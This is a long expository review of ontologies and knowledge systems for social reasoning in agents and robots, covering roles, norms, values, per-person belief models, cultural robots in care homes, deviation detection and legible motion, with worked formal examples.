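One widely used treatment of roles grew out of DOLCE, the Descriptive Ontology for Linguistic and Cognitive Engineering, which dates from the early 2000s. DOLCE is a foundational ontology, which contains only very general categories, such as objects, events and qualities. Designers add the more specific categories of their own domain, such as libraries or phones, under these. Borgo, Ferrario and colleagues explain in *DOLCE* (2023) that the ontology is "descriptive" because it aims to make explicit the categories that people already use, under the influence of language, human cognition and social practices. For example, DOLCE distinguishes a statue from the bronze it is made of, because the bronze existed before the statue and can outlast it.

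DOLCE's designers derived these categories from philosophical and linguistic analysis rather than from testing people. The ontology has stayed stable for twenty years, and others have used it to improve resources such as WordNet, a large database of English words. This is good evidence that DOLCE is useful, but weaker evidence that it matches how people think.

The original DOLCE did not formalise roles. Masolo, Ferrario and colleagues (2004), in *Social Roles and their Descriptions*, added them by treating each role as an individual thing that the ontology can describe, alongside people and schools. They did the same for the social conventions that define roles. In this extension, CF(x, y, t) means that concept y classifies thing x at time t. A concept is a role if it meets two conditions. It must depend on something outside whoever plays it, as being a teacher depends on there being pupils.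 It must also be "anti-rigid":

AR(y) = ∀x,t ( CF(x, y, t) → ∃t′ ( PRE(x, t′) ∧ ¬CF(x, y, t′) ) )

PRE(x, t′) means that x is present at t′, so the formula requires everything that ever plays the role to exist at some time without playing it. This is slightly too strict. John I of France became king at birth in 1316 and died five days later, still king, so under this definition being King of France is not a role. Requiring only that he could have existed without being king would probably be closer to the ordinary idea of a role.

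Borgo and colleagues work through a case in which Mr. Potter, the teacher of class 2C, resigns at the start of the spring break and Mrs. Bumblebee takes over after it. Mary also leaves the class at the start of the break, and a new student, John, joins at the end.

| | Before the break | During the break | After the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher of 2C | Potter | Nobody | Bumblebee |
| Mary is a student of 2C | Yes | No | No |
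| John is a student of 2C | No | No | Yes |

The role of 2C's teacher exists throughout, even while it is vacant. Bumblebee replaces Potter, but John does not replace Mary, because the student role doesn't differentiate between the people who play it. Borgo and colleagues capture the difference with an axiom that applies to the teacher role but not to the student role:

CF(x, y, t) ∧ CF(x′, y, t) → x = x′

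At most one person can fill such a role at a time. If the school later lets two people share the job, a reasoner with this axiom will infer that they are the same person, or report a contradiction if its input includes a statement that they are different people.

### One towed car, two descriptions

Aldo Gangemi and Peter Mika published Descriptions and Situations in 2003. It treats whole episodes in a similar way. A situation is a set of facts as an observer describes them. A description is a plan, a norm, a diagnosis or some other scheme for interpreting facts. It defines roles, which classify people and things, and tasks, which classify actions. Lazzari, De Giorgis and colleagues (2024), in *Sandra*, give a precise condition for when a situation s satisfies a description d. They count everything that a description defines as a role, and for simple descriptions, which contain no others,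 the condition is:

s satisfies d if and only if, for every role r in d, some entity in s falls under r

They also score partial matches by dividing the number of filled roles by the number of roles in the description.

Suppose a neighbour looks out at three in the morning and sees a man towing Ana's car away. A designer has written two descriptions:

Theft = {Taker, Holder, Item, Removal}

Repossession = {Taker, Holder, Item, Removal, UnpaidLoan}

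The man is the taker, Ana is the holder, the car is the item and the towing is the removal. Based on what the neighbour has seen, theft scores 4/4 and repossession 4/5. In the morning the neighbour learns that Ana bought the car on credit and stopped paying in June, so the situation now satisfies both descriptions. Under theft, the man is a thief and the car is stolen property, while under repossession he is a lender's agent and the car is collateral.

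Lazzari and colleagues give the example of an episode involving Bob, a company and a laptop that can be read both as a purchase and as a contest win. They point out that designers using ordinary logic would declare these two classes disjoint, meaning that nothing can belong to both. A reasoner that put the episode in both would then face a contradiction. In Descriptions and Situations, the two readings are individual things rather than classes, and the episode is related to each of them, so it can satisfy both.

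Keeping both readings is useful in a courtroom, where two lawyers will argue for them, or in medicine, where a doctor wants every diagnosis that fits. But the neighbour would drop the idea of theft on seeing the loan contract, and the definition doesn't allow this. New facts can fill more roles but never empty one, so a situation that satisfies *Theft* will continue to satisfy it. The designer could add "without any right to the car" to the description, but then the program would have to establish that no such right exists.

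The roles can also be too coarse. Lazzari and colleagues define a refund by a consumer, a business and an item, the same three roles that define a purchase, so every purchase also fits the definition of a refund. Tomic and colleagues' program rejected the exchange between Sally and the robot Nao as a failed purchase. Lazzari and colleagues' definition could not be used to decide whether that exchange was a purchase or a refund, because a set of roles does not record who gave what to whom.

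*Sandra* is a program that turns such descriptions into regions of a vector space, so that a neural network can place a scene in one or more of them. It outperformed the baseline models on visual puzzles and on a collection of clothing images. Neither test measured whether people would identify a purchase in the same scenes as the program.

### What makes people a group

Gangemi's 2008 paper *Norms and plans as unification criteria for social collectives* applies Descriptions and Situations to groups. Twelve people on a station platform share a location and perhaps a destination, but they may be otherwise unconnected. If they are a choir on its way to a concert, a plan gives each of them a part to sing, and norms oblige them to turn up on time. An agent could not tell the choir from twelve strangers by their location alone. The plan also explains how the choir can survive the replacement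 of all its members, which a set of twelve people cannot.

Bottazzi and Ferrario (2009) extended DOLCE to express what it means for a norm to be valid in an organisation and for an agent to be affiliated with one. An agent that recorded a norm's validity separately from people's behaviour could store both Westbury's bylaw against cycling and the wardens' habit of ignoring it.

### Values as statements that someone makes

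Norms usually serve something that people care about, such as safety or privacy. In 2024, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues included such values in *An Ontology for Value Awareness Engineering*, along with agents, norms, outcomes and statements. They wanted a common vocabulary for researchers who disagree about what to judge by values. Some judge the states of the world that a norm leads to, while others hold that actions or norms promote or demote values in themselves.

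The ontology can represent both views because it treats a value judgement as a statement by an agent in a context, and a statement is a kind of description in the sense of Descriptions and Situations. It can include both "Ana states that cameras in the care home promote safety" and "Ben states that they demote dignity" without specifying who is right.

It is written in OWL, with extra rules in SWRL, the Semantic Web Rule Language, which adds if-then rules to OWL. The core has seven SWRL rules, for properties of relations such as transitivity. With simplified names, a transitivity rule for ranking values is:

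ranksAbove(?u, ?v) ∧ ranksAbove(?v, ?w) → ranksAbove(?u, ?w)

The question marks indicate variables. If a care home ranks safety above privacy and privacy above convenience, the reasoner infers that it ranks safety above convenience. People's rankings are sometimes circular, so this rule may not hold for a particular person.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues then tried to express three published theories in the ontology:

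- Montes and Sierra search for the best settings of adjustable norms, such as a tax rate, and judge them by the states of society that follow.
- Osman and d'Inverno arrange values in a taxonomy that runs from abstract concepts down to properties that a program can measure, with weights that depend on context.
- Serramia and colleagues choose, from a pool of candidate norms, the set that best supports a ranking of values within a budget.

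The ontology could express most of the concepts in these theories and some of their worked examples without contradictions. The number of axioms per concept also fell from 100 in the first case to about 25 in the third. But the ontology could not always do the calculations, because OWL and SWRL are poor at adding up numbers. A program outside the ontology would have to estimate, for instance, how well a set of norms serves equality.

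### Policies, preferences and norms on the Web

Designers of software agents for the Web have a more immediate need for shared vocabularies, because their agents encounter services whose rules other people wrote. The World Wide Web Consortium has recommended one vocabulary, ODRL, for stating who may use which content and how. The PENNI project (Policy Enabled Next geNeration Internet) proposes a broader one in OWL. It covers policies that govern services and devices, preferences that guide an agent on behalf of its user, and norms that govern organisations.

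All three use nearly the same template. A rule has a subject, an action or other predicate, an object and an "intent", and some rules also have a purpose. For policies and norms, the intent is a permission, a prohibition, an obligation or a dispensation, which releases someone from an obligation. A preference's intent is strong or weak, and an agent may relax a weak preference to satisfy another. In PENNI's main example, Alice needs physiotherapy, and her children Lucy and Pete have agents that look for appointments. A strong preference requires that Alice's insurance cover the physiotherapist. A usage policy allows the children's agents to process her medical data to schedule appointments, provided they have obtained the authority to do so.

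The purpose field captures something people care about, since Alice might be happy for an agent to use her records to book a physiotherapist but not to sell her a mattress. However, the template has no field for expectations. PENNI uses the same template for legal, regulatory and social norms, so the rule that customers stand in line would have the same form as a data protection law, even though the rule depends on what customers expect of one another.

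### A standard for robots

IEEE 7007-2021, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, is a set of ontologies for "ethically driven" robots and automation systems. IEEE (2021) presents it as a development guideline and a reference taxonomy to help engineers, ethicists and others understand one another. *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues, 2023) describes its five parts, one for general categories and the others for norms and ethical principles, data privacy, transparency and accountability, and the handling of violations.

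Houghtaling and colleagues illustrate the standard with a robot that advises a human team during a flood. One norm obliges the team to send emergency services to areas at high risk, and another forbids evacuating people into an unsafe area. They express both norms as SWRL rules. With simplified names, the prohibition is:

Area(?a) ∧ hasProperty(?a, unsafe)
∧ Evacuation(?x) ∧ hasDestination(?x, ?a)
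∧ ProhibitionNorm(?n) ∧ constrains(?n, ?x)
→ hasState(?n, activated) ∧ hasState(?x, disabled)

If a planned evacuation leads to an area that someone has marked as unsafe, and the norm constrains that evacuation, the norm becomes active and the robot may no longer recommend it. The norm does not apply to an area that nobody has assessed, so it would not stop the robot from sending people there. It also does not distinguish degrees of danger. If the only building within reach is a school with a wet ground floor, a human team would compare it with the roof on which the residents are sitting, but the norm rules out the school as soon as someone marks it unsafe.

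The standard provides terms for describing, for example, a care robot that follows one ethical theory and a monitor that detects a violation, without prescribing particular norms or theories. However, its axioms rule out holding an autonomous system responsible for a violation when it acts alone. Houghtaling and colleagues argue that such a system has no legal personality and cannot tell right from wrong, and that the people who design and deploy it can answer for the harm. This is a substantive moral and legal position that many people would accept but others dispute, and an organisation that uses the vocabulary also commits to it.

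### Competency questions

Designers often specify and test an ontology with competency questions, which it should be able to answer once it contains facts. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues started from seven such questions, including "How do norms affect agents?" and one about which properties of an outcome or norm relate to a given value in a given context. They then checked that the ontology covered all seven, scanned it for common design mistakes and ran a reasoner to check its logic. Houghtaling and colleagues list similar questions for the IEEE standard, such as who is responsible when a system violates a norm.

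Such questions reveal gaps. An ontology that can't express "Who was the teacher of 2C during the break?" needs a better account of roles. But an ontology can pass all of them and still contradict the views of everyone who lives in the care home, because the designers choose the questions, enter the facts and decide what counts as a good answer. If someone replaced every "promotes" with "demotes" in the care home's file, the question about properties and values would still produce an answer just as easily.

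PENNI contains a small example of what these checks can miss. Its documentation introduces a rule that lets Lucy's and Pete's agents obtain a copy of Alice's medical data, but the OWL code below it names Alice's agent as the subject. A reasoner will not flag the mismatch, because a permission for Alice's agent is consistent, so only someone who knows the rule's purpose will notice it.

To test agreement with people, a researcher could ask fifty nurses who had no part in writing the ontology to list the norms that apply to a care robot's plan, then compare their lists with the reasoner's. The evaluations of the value ontology and the IEEE standard included no such comparison. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues plan to test whether their ontology works in a simulated or deployed system, and Houghtaling and colleagues expect better validation once people build applications on the standard. A working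 application would show that engineers can use these vocabularies, but not whether nurses would agree with the results.

### Exceptions

OWL makes exceptions difficult because it is monotonic: adding a fact never removes a conclusion. Suppose a designer writes the following axioms, where ⊑ means "is a subclass of":

TakingWithoutConsent ⊑ Theft

Repossession ⊑ ¬Theft

The towing of Ana's car belongs to both classes on the left, so it both is and is not a theft, and the ontology is inconsistent. The designer can narrow the first axiom:

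TakingWithoutConsent ⊓ ¬Repossession ⊑ Theft

This removes the contradiction but causes the same problem as excluding librarians from the library's visitors. The reasoner will not classify a real theft as theft until someone states that it was not a repossession. The designer will also want exceptions for police tow trucks and for a neighbour who moves a car away from a fire. Each exception requires changing the axiom and stating, for every ordinary theft, that the exception does not apply.

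SWRL rules do not solve this, because they are also monotonic and have no "unless". Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had this problem with sets of norms. Their ontology has a class for conflict-free norm systems, but the reasoner could not infer which systems belong to it, because it cannot infer that there are no conflicts from having found none.

Other rule languages allow this step. In many of them, "not" means "the program cannot prove that":

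theft(X) ← taking_without_consent(X), not repossession(X)

With this rule, a program classifies the towing as theft at three in the morning and withdraws that conclusion when the loan contract turns up, much as the neighbour does. Governatori and Rotolo's defeasible logic does something similar by ranking its rules. Another option is SHACL, a World Wide Web Consortium language for checking data against requirements. It treats the data it is given as complete, so it could flag any taking for which the file contains neither the owner's consent nor an unpaid loan. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues intend to explore SHACL.

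All these methods need a policy for missing information. A program that assumes unrecorded loans don't exist will accuse honest repossession agents whose paperwork is late, while one that waits for proof before accusing anyone will let some thieves take cars. There is a similar choice when a permission and a prohibition conflict. PENNI suggests either a default, such as letting prohibitions win, or a further policy that decides between rules. The right default depends on which mistake people find more acceptable.

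### Checking norms and choosing values

Language models can now do much of the work of writing an ontology. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that use them to extract concepts, match one ontology to another and draft whole ontologies. One of these, NeOn-GPT, follows the method that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used to build their ontology. Feng and colleagues consider such output unreliable without controls, because it can contain contradictions and the meanings of terms can drift. They recommend using language models to propose and explain changes, and using OWL reasoners, SHACL checks, regression tests and human governance to determine which to accept.

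The human part of this arrangement is hard to automate. Houghtaling and colleagues describe a care robot whose elderly user refuses to take medicine at the prescribed time. The robot could accept the refusal out of respect for the user's autonomy, or persist in order to prevent harm. If a language model drafted norms that both required and forbade the robot to persist, suitable axioms would expose the conflict. A SHACL check could reject a norm that did not say whom it binds. But an ontology that ranks autonomy first and one that ranks preventing harm first could both pass every such check. The designer might take the ranking from a survey of the residents, but someone would still have to decide to ask the residents rather than their doctors or their children, which a reasoner cannot do.

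## Robots that keep a model of each person, from 2010

An OWL file normally describes a single state of affairs, which is awkward for a robot that works with people. If a cereal box hides a cup from Ana but not from the robot, "the cup is visible" is false for Ana and true for the robot. A reasoner that found both statements in one ontology would report a contradiction. *ORO, a knowledge management platform for cognitive architectures in robotics* (Lemaignan, Ros and colleagues, 2010) describes a platform that avoids this problem by letting a robot reason over several models in parallel.

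ORO stands for OpenRobots Ontology. *Artificial cognition for social human–robot interaction* (Lemaignan, Warnier and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works inside a complete robot. The robot's other programs, which track the room, interpret speech and plan tasks, share information through a central server. They post statements there as triples, such as BOOK1 isOn TABLE, and after each change a reasoner adds any statements that logically follow.

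When the robot detects a new person, the server starts a separate ontology for that person. All the ontologies share common-sense knowledge, such as the fact that a bottle is a graspable, cylindrical container within a certain range of sizes. They differ in the facts that depend on a person's viewpoint. About ten times a second, a program called Spark places a virtual camera at the person's eyes in a 3D model of the room and checks which objects are in view. It also estimates which ones the person can reach.

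This constant refreshing avoids much of OWL's trouble with exceptions, because Spark withdraws facts that no longer hold, and the conclusions that depended on them disappear too.

### Which cup Ana means

Suppose a red cup stands on the table between Ana and the robot, and a blue cup stands behind the cereal box.

| | Robot's own model | Robot's model of Ana |
|---|---|---|
| RED_CUP isVisible | true | true |
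| BLUE_CUP isVisible | true | false |

Ana says, "Give me the cup." The language program first looks for anything that is a cup:

find(?obj type Cup) ⇒ RED_CUP, BLUE_CUP

The word "the" suggests that Ana means a particular cup that she knows about. The program therefore keeps only the candidates visible in Ana's model, which leaves the red cup. It posts a statement that Ana desires an act of giving that involves RED_CUP, and this prompts the robot's controller to act.

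Lemaignan and colleagues demonstrated this reasoning with video tapes. A man carrying a large box asked a robot called Jido for "the video tape" when one tape lay on the table and another lay inside a cardboard box, where only the robot could see it. Jido settled on the tape on the table. A second person then asked, "What's in the box?" Two boxes were visible to both of them, so Jido asked which one. The person pointed and said, "This box." A rule in the ontology combined the pointing with the direction of the person's gaze:

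pointsAt(?ag, ?obj) ∧ looksAt(?ag, ?obj) → focusesOn(?ag, ?obj)

Developmental psychologists have tested the first request on children, which provides a human benchmark. The child is in a room with two balls, only one of which an adult can see. When the adult asks for "the ball", the child hands over the one the adult can see, without asking which is meant. Lemaignan and colleagues also had robots reproduce a test of false beliefs, in which one person leaves the room and another moves an object to a new hiding place. Children who have not yet learned to separate their own knowledge from other people's expect the first person to look in the new place. A robot with separate models can keep the old location in that person's model and the new one in its own.

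But visibility is only a rough guide to what someone means. If Ana had put the blue cup behind the box herself and then asked, "Where's the cup?", the same rule would select the red one, although people don't ask where a cup is when they're looking at it. If she were already drinking from the red cup when she said "Give me the cup", she would presumably want the blue one. Jido's language program has other rules of thumb, such as preferring an object that someone has just mentioned, but a listener would also consider what Ana could want.

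A typical experiment involved about ten objects. The robot knew all of them in advance and identified each by a printed marker. Lemaignan and colleagues say they cannot claim a general ability to connect words with things, which would have to take into account cultural background, emotional state and much else. They describe the exchanges with Jido step by step but do not report how often a robot chose what the speaker meant.

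The designers also had to correct some concepts by hand. ORO takes its most general classes from OpenCyc, a large common-sense ontology in which an object is anything at least partly tangible, including people and the Earth. Few people would call a person an object, so the designers attached the word "object" to OpenCyc's narrower class of artifacts. This helps in a kitchen, but the word probably no longer covers natural things such as pebbles.

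A guessing game also showed that ORO has no good way to separate facts internal to the robot from those that both players share. In the game, one player thinks of an object on the table, and the robot tries to identify it with as few yes-or-no questions as possible. Some of the robot's facts, such as "this concept came up in the last few seconds", distinguish objects well but are meaningless to the other player.

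It also doesn't handle overlapping contexts. The robot changes perspective by swapping one complete set of beliefs for another, but someone at a staff party in a library is in several contexts at once. *The Observer-Situation Lattice* (2026) proposes storing all beliefs in one ordered structure, indexed by observer and situation, so that a robot would not need separate modules for context and for other people's beliefs.

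ORO is still in use. The manufacturer PAL Robotics loads it onto its robots, along with a newer server that can also keep separate models for different agents. A short program in PAL Robotics' *Knowledge and reasoning* shows how an alert can depend on one social fact. The program records that a robot called Ari is in the kitchen and sets an alert for any robot in a place that belongs to Clara. The alert is triggered only when the program adds that the kitchen belongs to Clara. It then prints "A robot entered Clara's kitchen: ari", although Ari has not moved. The condition describes being in a place, while the message describes entering one, and the reasoner cannot detect the difference.

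### Opening the refrigerator and sharing the work

ORO's designers contrast it with KnowRob, a knowledge system from 2009 that centres on what a robot needs to know to do its own tasks. *The CRAM Cognitive Architecture for Robot Manipulation in Everyday Activities* (2023) describes this kind of knowledge. A robot can look up a refrigerator's parts, their 3D shapes and a model of how the door moves. It can also look up that a screw cap comes off with a twist. ORO has little of this knowledge, but a robot needs it to get milk out of the refrigerator, even if it already knows who can see the milk.

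The two systems also differ in when they calculate spatial relations. KnowRob calculates a relation, such as whether the cup is on the table, when another program requests it, while ORO calculates all such relations in advance. KnowRob's approach handles large numbers of objects better, but ORO's lets the robot respond to changes that no program has queried, such as Ana coming within reach of the cup.

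KnowRob's second generation, from 2018, replaced OpenCyc with a combination of DOLCE and a version of Descriptions and Situations, according to McCain, Jaldi and colleagues in *Towards a Modular Ontology for Autonomous Robotic Orchestration*. It also added simulation and a memory of past episodes. A robot can learn a lot about refrigerators from its own past attempts, but it probably won't learn that a guest should ask before opening one unless someone complains.

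A factory robot needs information about which jobs its human colleagues can do. Umbrico, Orlandini and Cesta (2020) found in *An Ontology for Human-Robot Collaboration* that CORA, an existing IEEE ontology for robotics, did not treat people as agents who work alone or with robots towards a common goal. The three parts of their ontology, SOHO, cover the physical environment, the behaviour of people and robots, and the production process. SOHO describes the capabilities and levels of autonomy of both workers and robots. A task can require one of four kinds of collaboration between them, each with a level of risk for the person.

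Two rules link capabilities to jobs. With simplified notation, they are:

hasCapability(a, c) ∧ requires(f, c) → canPerform(a, f)

canPerform(a, f) ∧ requires(t, f) → canBeAssignedTo(t, a)

If tightening a bolt requires gripping and Ana can grip, she can perform that function, and the planner may assign her a task that includes it. But the first rule requires only one matching capability, so if the function also required good eyesight, a robot that could grip but not see would still qualify. A designer can avoid this by combining the two requirements into one capability.

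Umbrico and colleagues also want robots to recognise what workers intend and relate it to the production goals. SOHO has terms for the goals and tasks, but it describes a worker mainly by capabilities and, unlike ORO, keeps no separate record of what each person can see. A robot that combined the two could tell that Ana was able to fetch a part but didn't know where it was.

### Tea, scones and cultural assumptions

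A person's habits and tastes are harder to observe than their line of sight. The CARESSES project tried to build a robot that would consider the habits and tastes of older people in care. *The CARESSES EU-Japan project* (2017) aimed to use national culture as a hint about a person while allowing for individual differences, to avoid stereotypes.

*Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Flow Management for Social Robots and Conversational Agents* (Grassi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa, 2021) describes the ontology's three layers. The first contains general concepts, such as *Tea* and *Coffee*, from all the cultures in the project, so that no drink is missing because it is rare in the user's country. The second contains an entry for each culture, with suitable sentences and the likelihood that someone from that culture views the concept positively. The third contains what the robot has learned about one person.

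Their example is Mrs Dorothy Smith, who identifies with English culture. Until the robot learns her own preferences, it relies on the English entry, which gives tea a higher likelihood than coffee, so it says, "I know that many English persons love tea. Do you?" If she says yes, the robot records the likelihood as "very high" in her own layer. If she says she hates tea, it records that there instead and leaves the English entry unchanged.

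A Bayesian network, a diagram of which probabilities depend on which, connects assumptions about a group to assumptions about a person. *Diversity-aware social robots meet people* (2022) describes how such a network can mirror the structure of the ontology and change as the robot gathers evidence. A simplified example with invented numbers shows the principle. Suppose 80 percent of English residents like tea. Of those who do, 60 percent also like scones, compared with 20 percent of the rest. Before Mrs Smith has spoken, the probability that she likes scones is

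0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52

If she says she likes tea, it rises to 0.6. If she says she doesn't, it falls to 0.2, and the robot would do better to bring up something else.

The first likelihoods came from experts in transcultural nursing and from Internet searches. They mostly concern what a person likes, which is different from what a community expects. If Mrs Smith enjoys greeting the robot with a bow, the robot can reasonably bow back, but it would be wrong to conclude that her English visitors expect a bow.

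### The trial in care homes

*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested the system in eight care homes in England and one in Japan during 2019. The researchers randomly assigned residents, within each gender, to three groups. One group used a Pepper, a humanoid robot about four feet tall, with the full cultural software. Another used a Pepper with a more limited version, and the third received only usual care. Residents with a robot had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks and did not know which version they had.

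The full version started from the resident's culture. It might wave to an English resident and bring up football, while the limited version might bow to the same resident and ask about sumo wrestling. The full version also applied what it learned about one topic to related ones. Both versions remembered answers and became more personal in the second week, so comparing them is a fair test of the cultural starting point and of applying what was learned to related topics.

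The care homes' staff nominated 134 residents, but only 33 completed the trial. Fifteen identified as English, fifteen as Indian and three as Japanese. The clearest result was on a standard scale of emotional wellbeing from 0 to 100, where higher is better:

| Group | Residents | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cultural robot | 12 | 83.0 | 89.3 |
| Limited robot | 11 | 74.2 | 74.9 |
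| Usual care | 10 | 82.8 | 67.6 |

After adjustment for starting scores, emotional wellbeing differed significantly between the full robot group and usual care (p = 0.019), and between the two robot groups combined and usual care (p = 0.031). Much of the gap comes from the fall in the group without a robot. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that some of these residents may have been disappointed to see others receive one. Emotional wellbeing was the only one of twelve outcomes to differ significantly in these comparisons. Loneliness did not, and it fell slightly more with the limited robot than with the full one.

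The trial did not establish that the cultural knowledge itself helped. After two weeks, residents rated the cultural competence of the full version at an average of 22.4 out of 28, and that of the limited version at 21.3. The paper reports near-significant advantages for the full version over the limited one on two measures of mental health (p = 0.065 and 0.066). But its results table gives p = 0.065 for the comparison with usual care, so either the text or the table must be wrong.

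Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the results "cautiously" support such robots. Middlesex University's *Culturally competent robots could improve mental health and loneliness in older people* (2020) makes the stronger claim that the results "demonstrate that culturally competent robots can improve mental health". The cautious conclusion is better justified, because each group had only ten to twelve people.

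Wellbeing and ratings of cultural competence don't measure whether the robot's model of Mrs Smith was accurate. The conversations could have tested this more directly. Before each question, the robot had an estimate of how likely the resident was to say yes. Comparing these estimates with the residents' answers across all topics would show how accurate the cultural guesses were, and how much they improved once the robot had learned about the person.

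### A worker skips a bin

None of these systems has a general way to represent that someone has done something unexpected. *OntoPret* (Ellis, Severyn and colleagues, October 2025) proposes an OWL ontology for representing this. A scenario, such as assembling a kit of parts, provides roles, and each role sets an expectation for the actor who performs it, whether a person or a machine. An observer then interprets the actor's behaviour as confirming or contradicting that expectation. The same role can set different expectations in different scenarios, and the same act can matter more in one scenario than in another. Speeding, for example, is more serious in controlled airspace than on a highway.

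The main axioms are:

Actor ⊑ ∃performsRole.Role

Role ⊑ ∃sets.Expectation

TaskOriented ⊑ ¬Deviation

Contradiction ⊑ ¬Confirmation

TaskOriented ⊑ ∀informs.Confirmation

Deviation ⊑ ∀informs.Contradiction

Under the first two, every actor performs at least one role and every role sets at least one expectation. The next two rule out behaviour that is both task-oriented and a deviation, and interpretations that are both a contradiction and a confirmation. In the last two, ∀ means "only", so a deviation can inform only interpretations that are contradictions. Behaviour has a third class, deception, which does not overlap with the other two.

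Ellis and colleagues apply this to a worker and a robot who collect components from bins. The robot has a model of the expected sequence and watches the worker, who skips a bin. According to the paper, the robot classifies the skip as a deviation because it contradicts the expectation that the assembler's role sets. The axioms alone do not take the robot that far. Suppose a program compares the worker's movements with the expected sequence and records a contradiction:

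skip1 informs i1

i1 is a Contradiction

therefore skip1 is not TaskOriented

The reasoner stops there because the skip could still be a deception or a behaviour that the ontology doesn't define. If someone enters that the skip is a deviation, the reasoner can infer that i1 is a contradiction, but that person has already done the interesting part, which is classifying the skip.

The robot also needs to know why the worker skipped the bin. Ellis and colleagues draw on the psychologist James Reason's classification of human error from 1990. A slip is a failure of execution, a lapse is a failure of memory, and a mistake is a faulty plan or judgement. A violation is deliberate. Suppose the missing part is a bracket from bin 4:

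| Class | What happened | A helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The worker reached for bin 4 but took a part from bin 5 | Point out the wrong part |
| Lapse | The worker was distracted and forgot bin 4 | Give a reminder or fetch the bracket |
| Mistake | The worker believed that this kit needs no bracket | Show the parts list |
| Violation | The worker left out the bracket to save time | Ask about the time pressure, or tell a supervisor if the kit is unsafe |

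A camera might catch a slip, since the hand goes to the wrong bin. The other three cases look the same to the robot, which sees a hand pass bin 4 and a kit without a bracket. Ellis and colleagues want the robot to work out whether the skip was accidental or intentional before it responds, but their classes of behaviour do not separate these causes.

A separate model of the worker, as in ORO, could help with some of this. If the parts list changed while the worker was out of the room, the worker's model would still contain the old list, which suggests a mistake. If the worker picked the bracket correctly for the last forty kits and a phone has just rung, a lapse is more likely. The worker may also be right. If the customer cancelled the brackets this morning and nobody updated the robot's model, there is still a real contradiction, but the error is in the robot's model.

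### Deviations that everyone expects

The axioms seem to rule out an ordinary case, in which the observer expects a deviation. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a sufficiently capable system may expect a behaviour that deviates from the task. Their other worked example is poker, where players expect one another to bluff.

The axiom about contradictions doesn't apply to the bluff, because it covers only deviations and the ontology classifies a bluff as a deception. A bluff can therefore inform a confirmation, and in the poker example it does so when it fits the machine's assessment of the game. Likewise, nobody at the table thinks that a player who bluffs has departed from the game.

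The footnote is harder to reconcile with the axioms. Suppose the worker skips bin 4 every Friday afternoon and the robot has learned to predict it:

skip2 is a Deviation

skip2 informs i2

i2 is a Confirmation

From the first two lines and the axiom about deviations, i2 is a contradiction. Nothing can be both a contradiction and a confirmation, so the ontology is inconsistent. Adding a second interpretation, one for the parts list and one for the prediction, does not help, because "only" covers every interpretation that the skip informs. The designer could weaken the axiom:

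Deviation ⊑ ∃informs.Contradiction

This requires at least one contradiction but allows a confirmation as well. The robot could then record both that the worker broke the instructions and that it had predicted this.

The difficulty arises because *Expectation* combines normative and empirical expectations, which Bicchieri separates. The parts example uses a normative expectation, that workers must follow the instructions, while the poker example includes an empirical one, that a player may be bluffing. On Friday afternoon the two kinds of expectation differ. If the supervisor also knows about the skipped bin and has stopped objecting, even the normative expectation may have changed, but the robot's list of steps has not.

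McCain and colleagues already use OntoPret's pattern for behaviour in the ontology they are building for a system that commands teams of robots, though the two projects share an author. The evidence for OntoPret itself consists of the two worked examples, which its designers wrote. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that it needs more extensive validation and a large amount of data from each domain before it can operate. It also needs a dedicated reasoning system to draw conclusions in real time, and they have not yet evaluated its structure against standard measures. They plan to connect it to programs that recognise intentions and to test it in simulated scenarios. The robot's answers will be easy to check in simulation, where the programmer chooses why a worker skips a bin, but real workers might not be sure of their reasons or might prefer not to give them to a robot.

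## Planning around what people expect of the agent, from 2013

The worker watches the robot while it checks for skipped bins. If its arm moves towards two neighbouring bins, the worker has to guess which one it will reach into. If it drives the long way round the bench, the worker may think it has broken down. Human-aware planning takes account of both the task and what a person believes and expects about the agent. ORO kept a separate model of what each person could see and reach. A human-aware planner also has to estimate what each person thinks the robot can do and is about to do.

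### Legible and predictable motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of a robot's movements. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Suppose a robot arm reaches for the right-hand one of two cups that stand close together. Going straight there is predictable, but for the first half of the movement it looks much like a reach for the left-hand cup. Swinging out to the right first is less direct but reveals the goal early.

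Both properties depend on a cost, C, which stands for how inefficient a movement seems to the observer. For reaching across a table, Dragan and colleagues add up the squared speed of the arm over the whole movement. The most predictable path is the one with the lowest cost. For legibility, they model what the observer will guess after the robot has moved from its start, S, to some point Q:

P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(S→Q) − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G))

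P(G) is how likely the observer thought goal G was beforehand, and V(Q, G) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to G. The formula compares the cost of reaching G via the path so far with the cost of going there directly. The most legible path gives the true goal the highest average probability, with early moments counting for more.

Suppose that either cup costs 10 to reach directly, that both are equally likely, and that the arm has used up 4 so far (the numbers are invented):

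| Path | Cheapest finish at the right cup | Cheapest finish at the left cup | Probability of the right cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6 | 6.3 | 0.57 |
| Exaggerated | 6.5 | 8 | 0.82 |

The exaggerated path wastes 0.5 if the goal is the right cup but 2 if it is the left one, so the observer has good reason to rule out the left.

Dragan and colleagues showed videos of both kinds of path to 432 people online. The moving character was a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human. Some participants drew the path they expected, watched a video and rated how well it matched. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, where random guessing would earn 2.5, the legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73. The predictable paths matched expectations better by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Both effects were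 small, and the second held for the dot and the human but not for HERB.

To find out why, the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object. Each described a different movement. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would have to come from the side, another that the robot would move one joint at a time, and another that it would push against the second object as a prop. The researchers therefore had no single expectation of HERB that they could have written into C.

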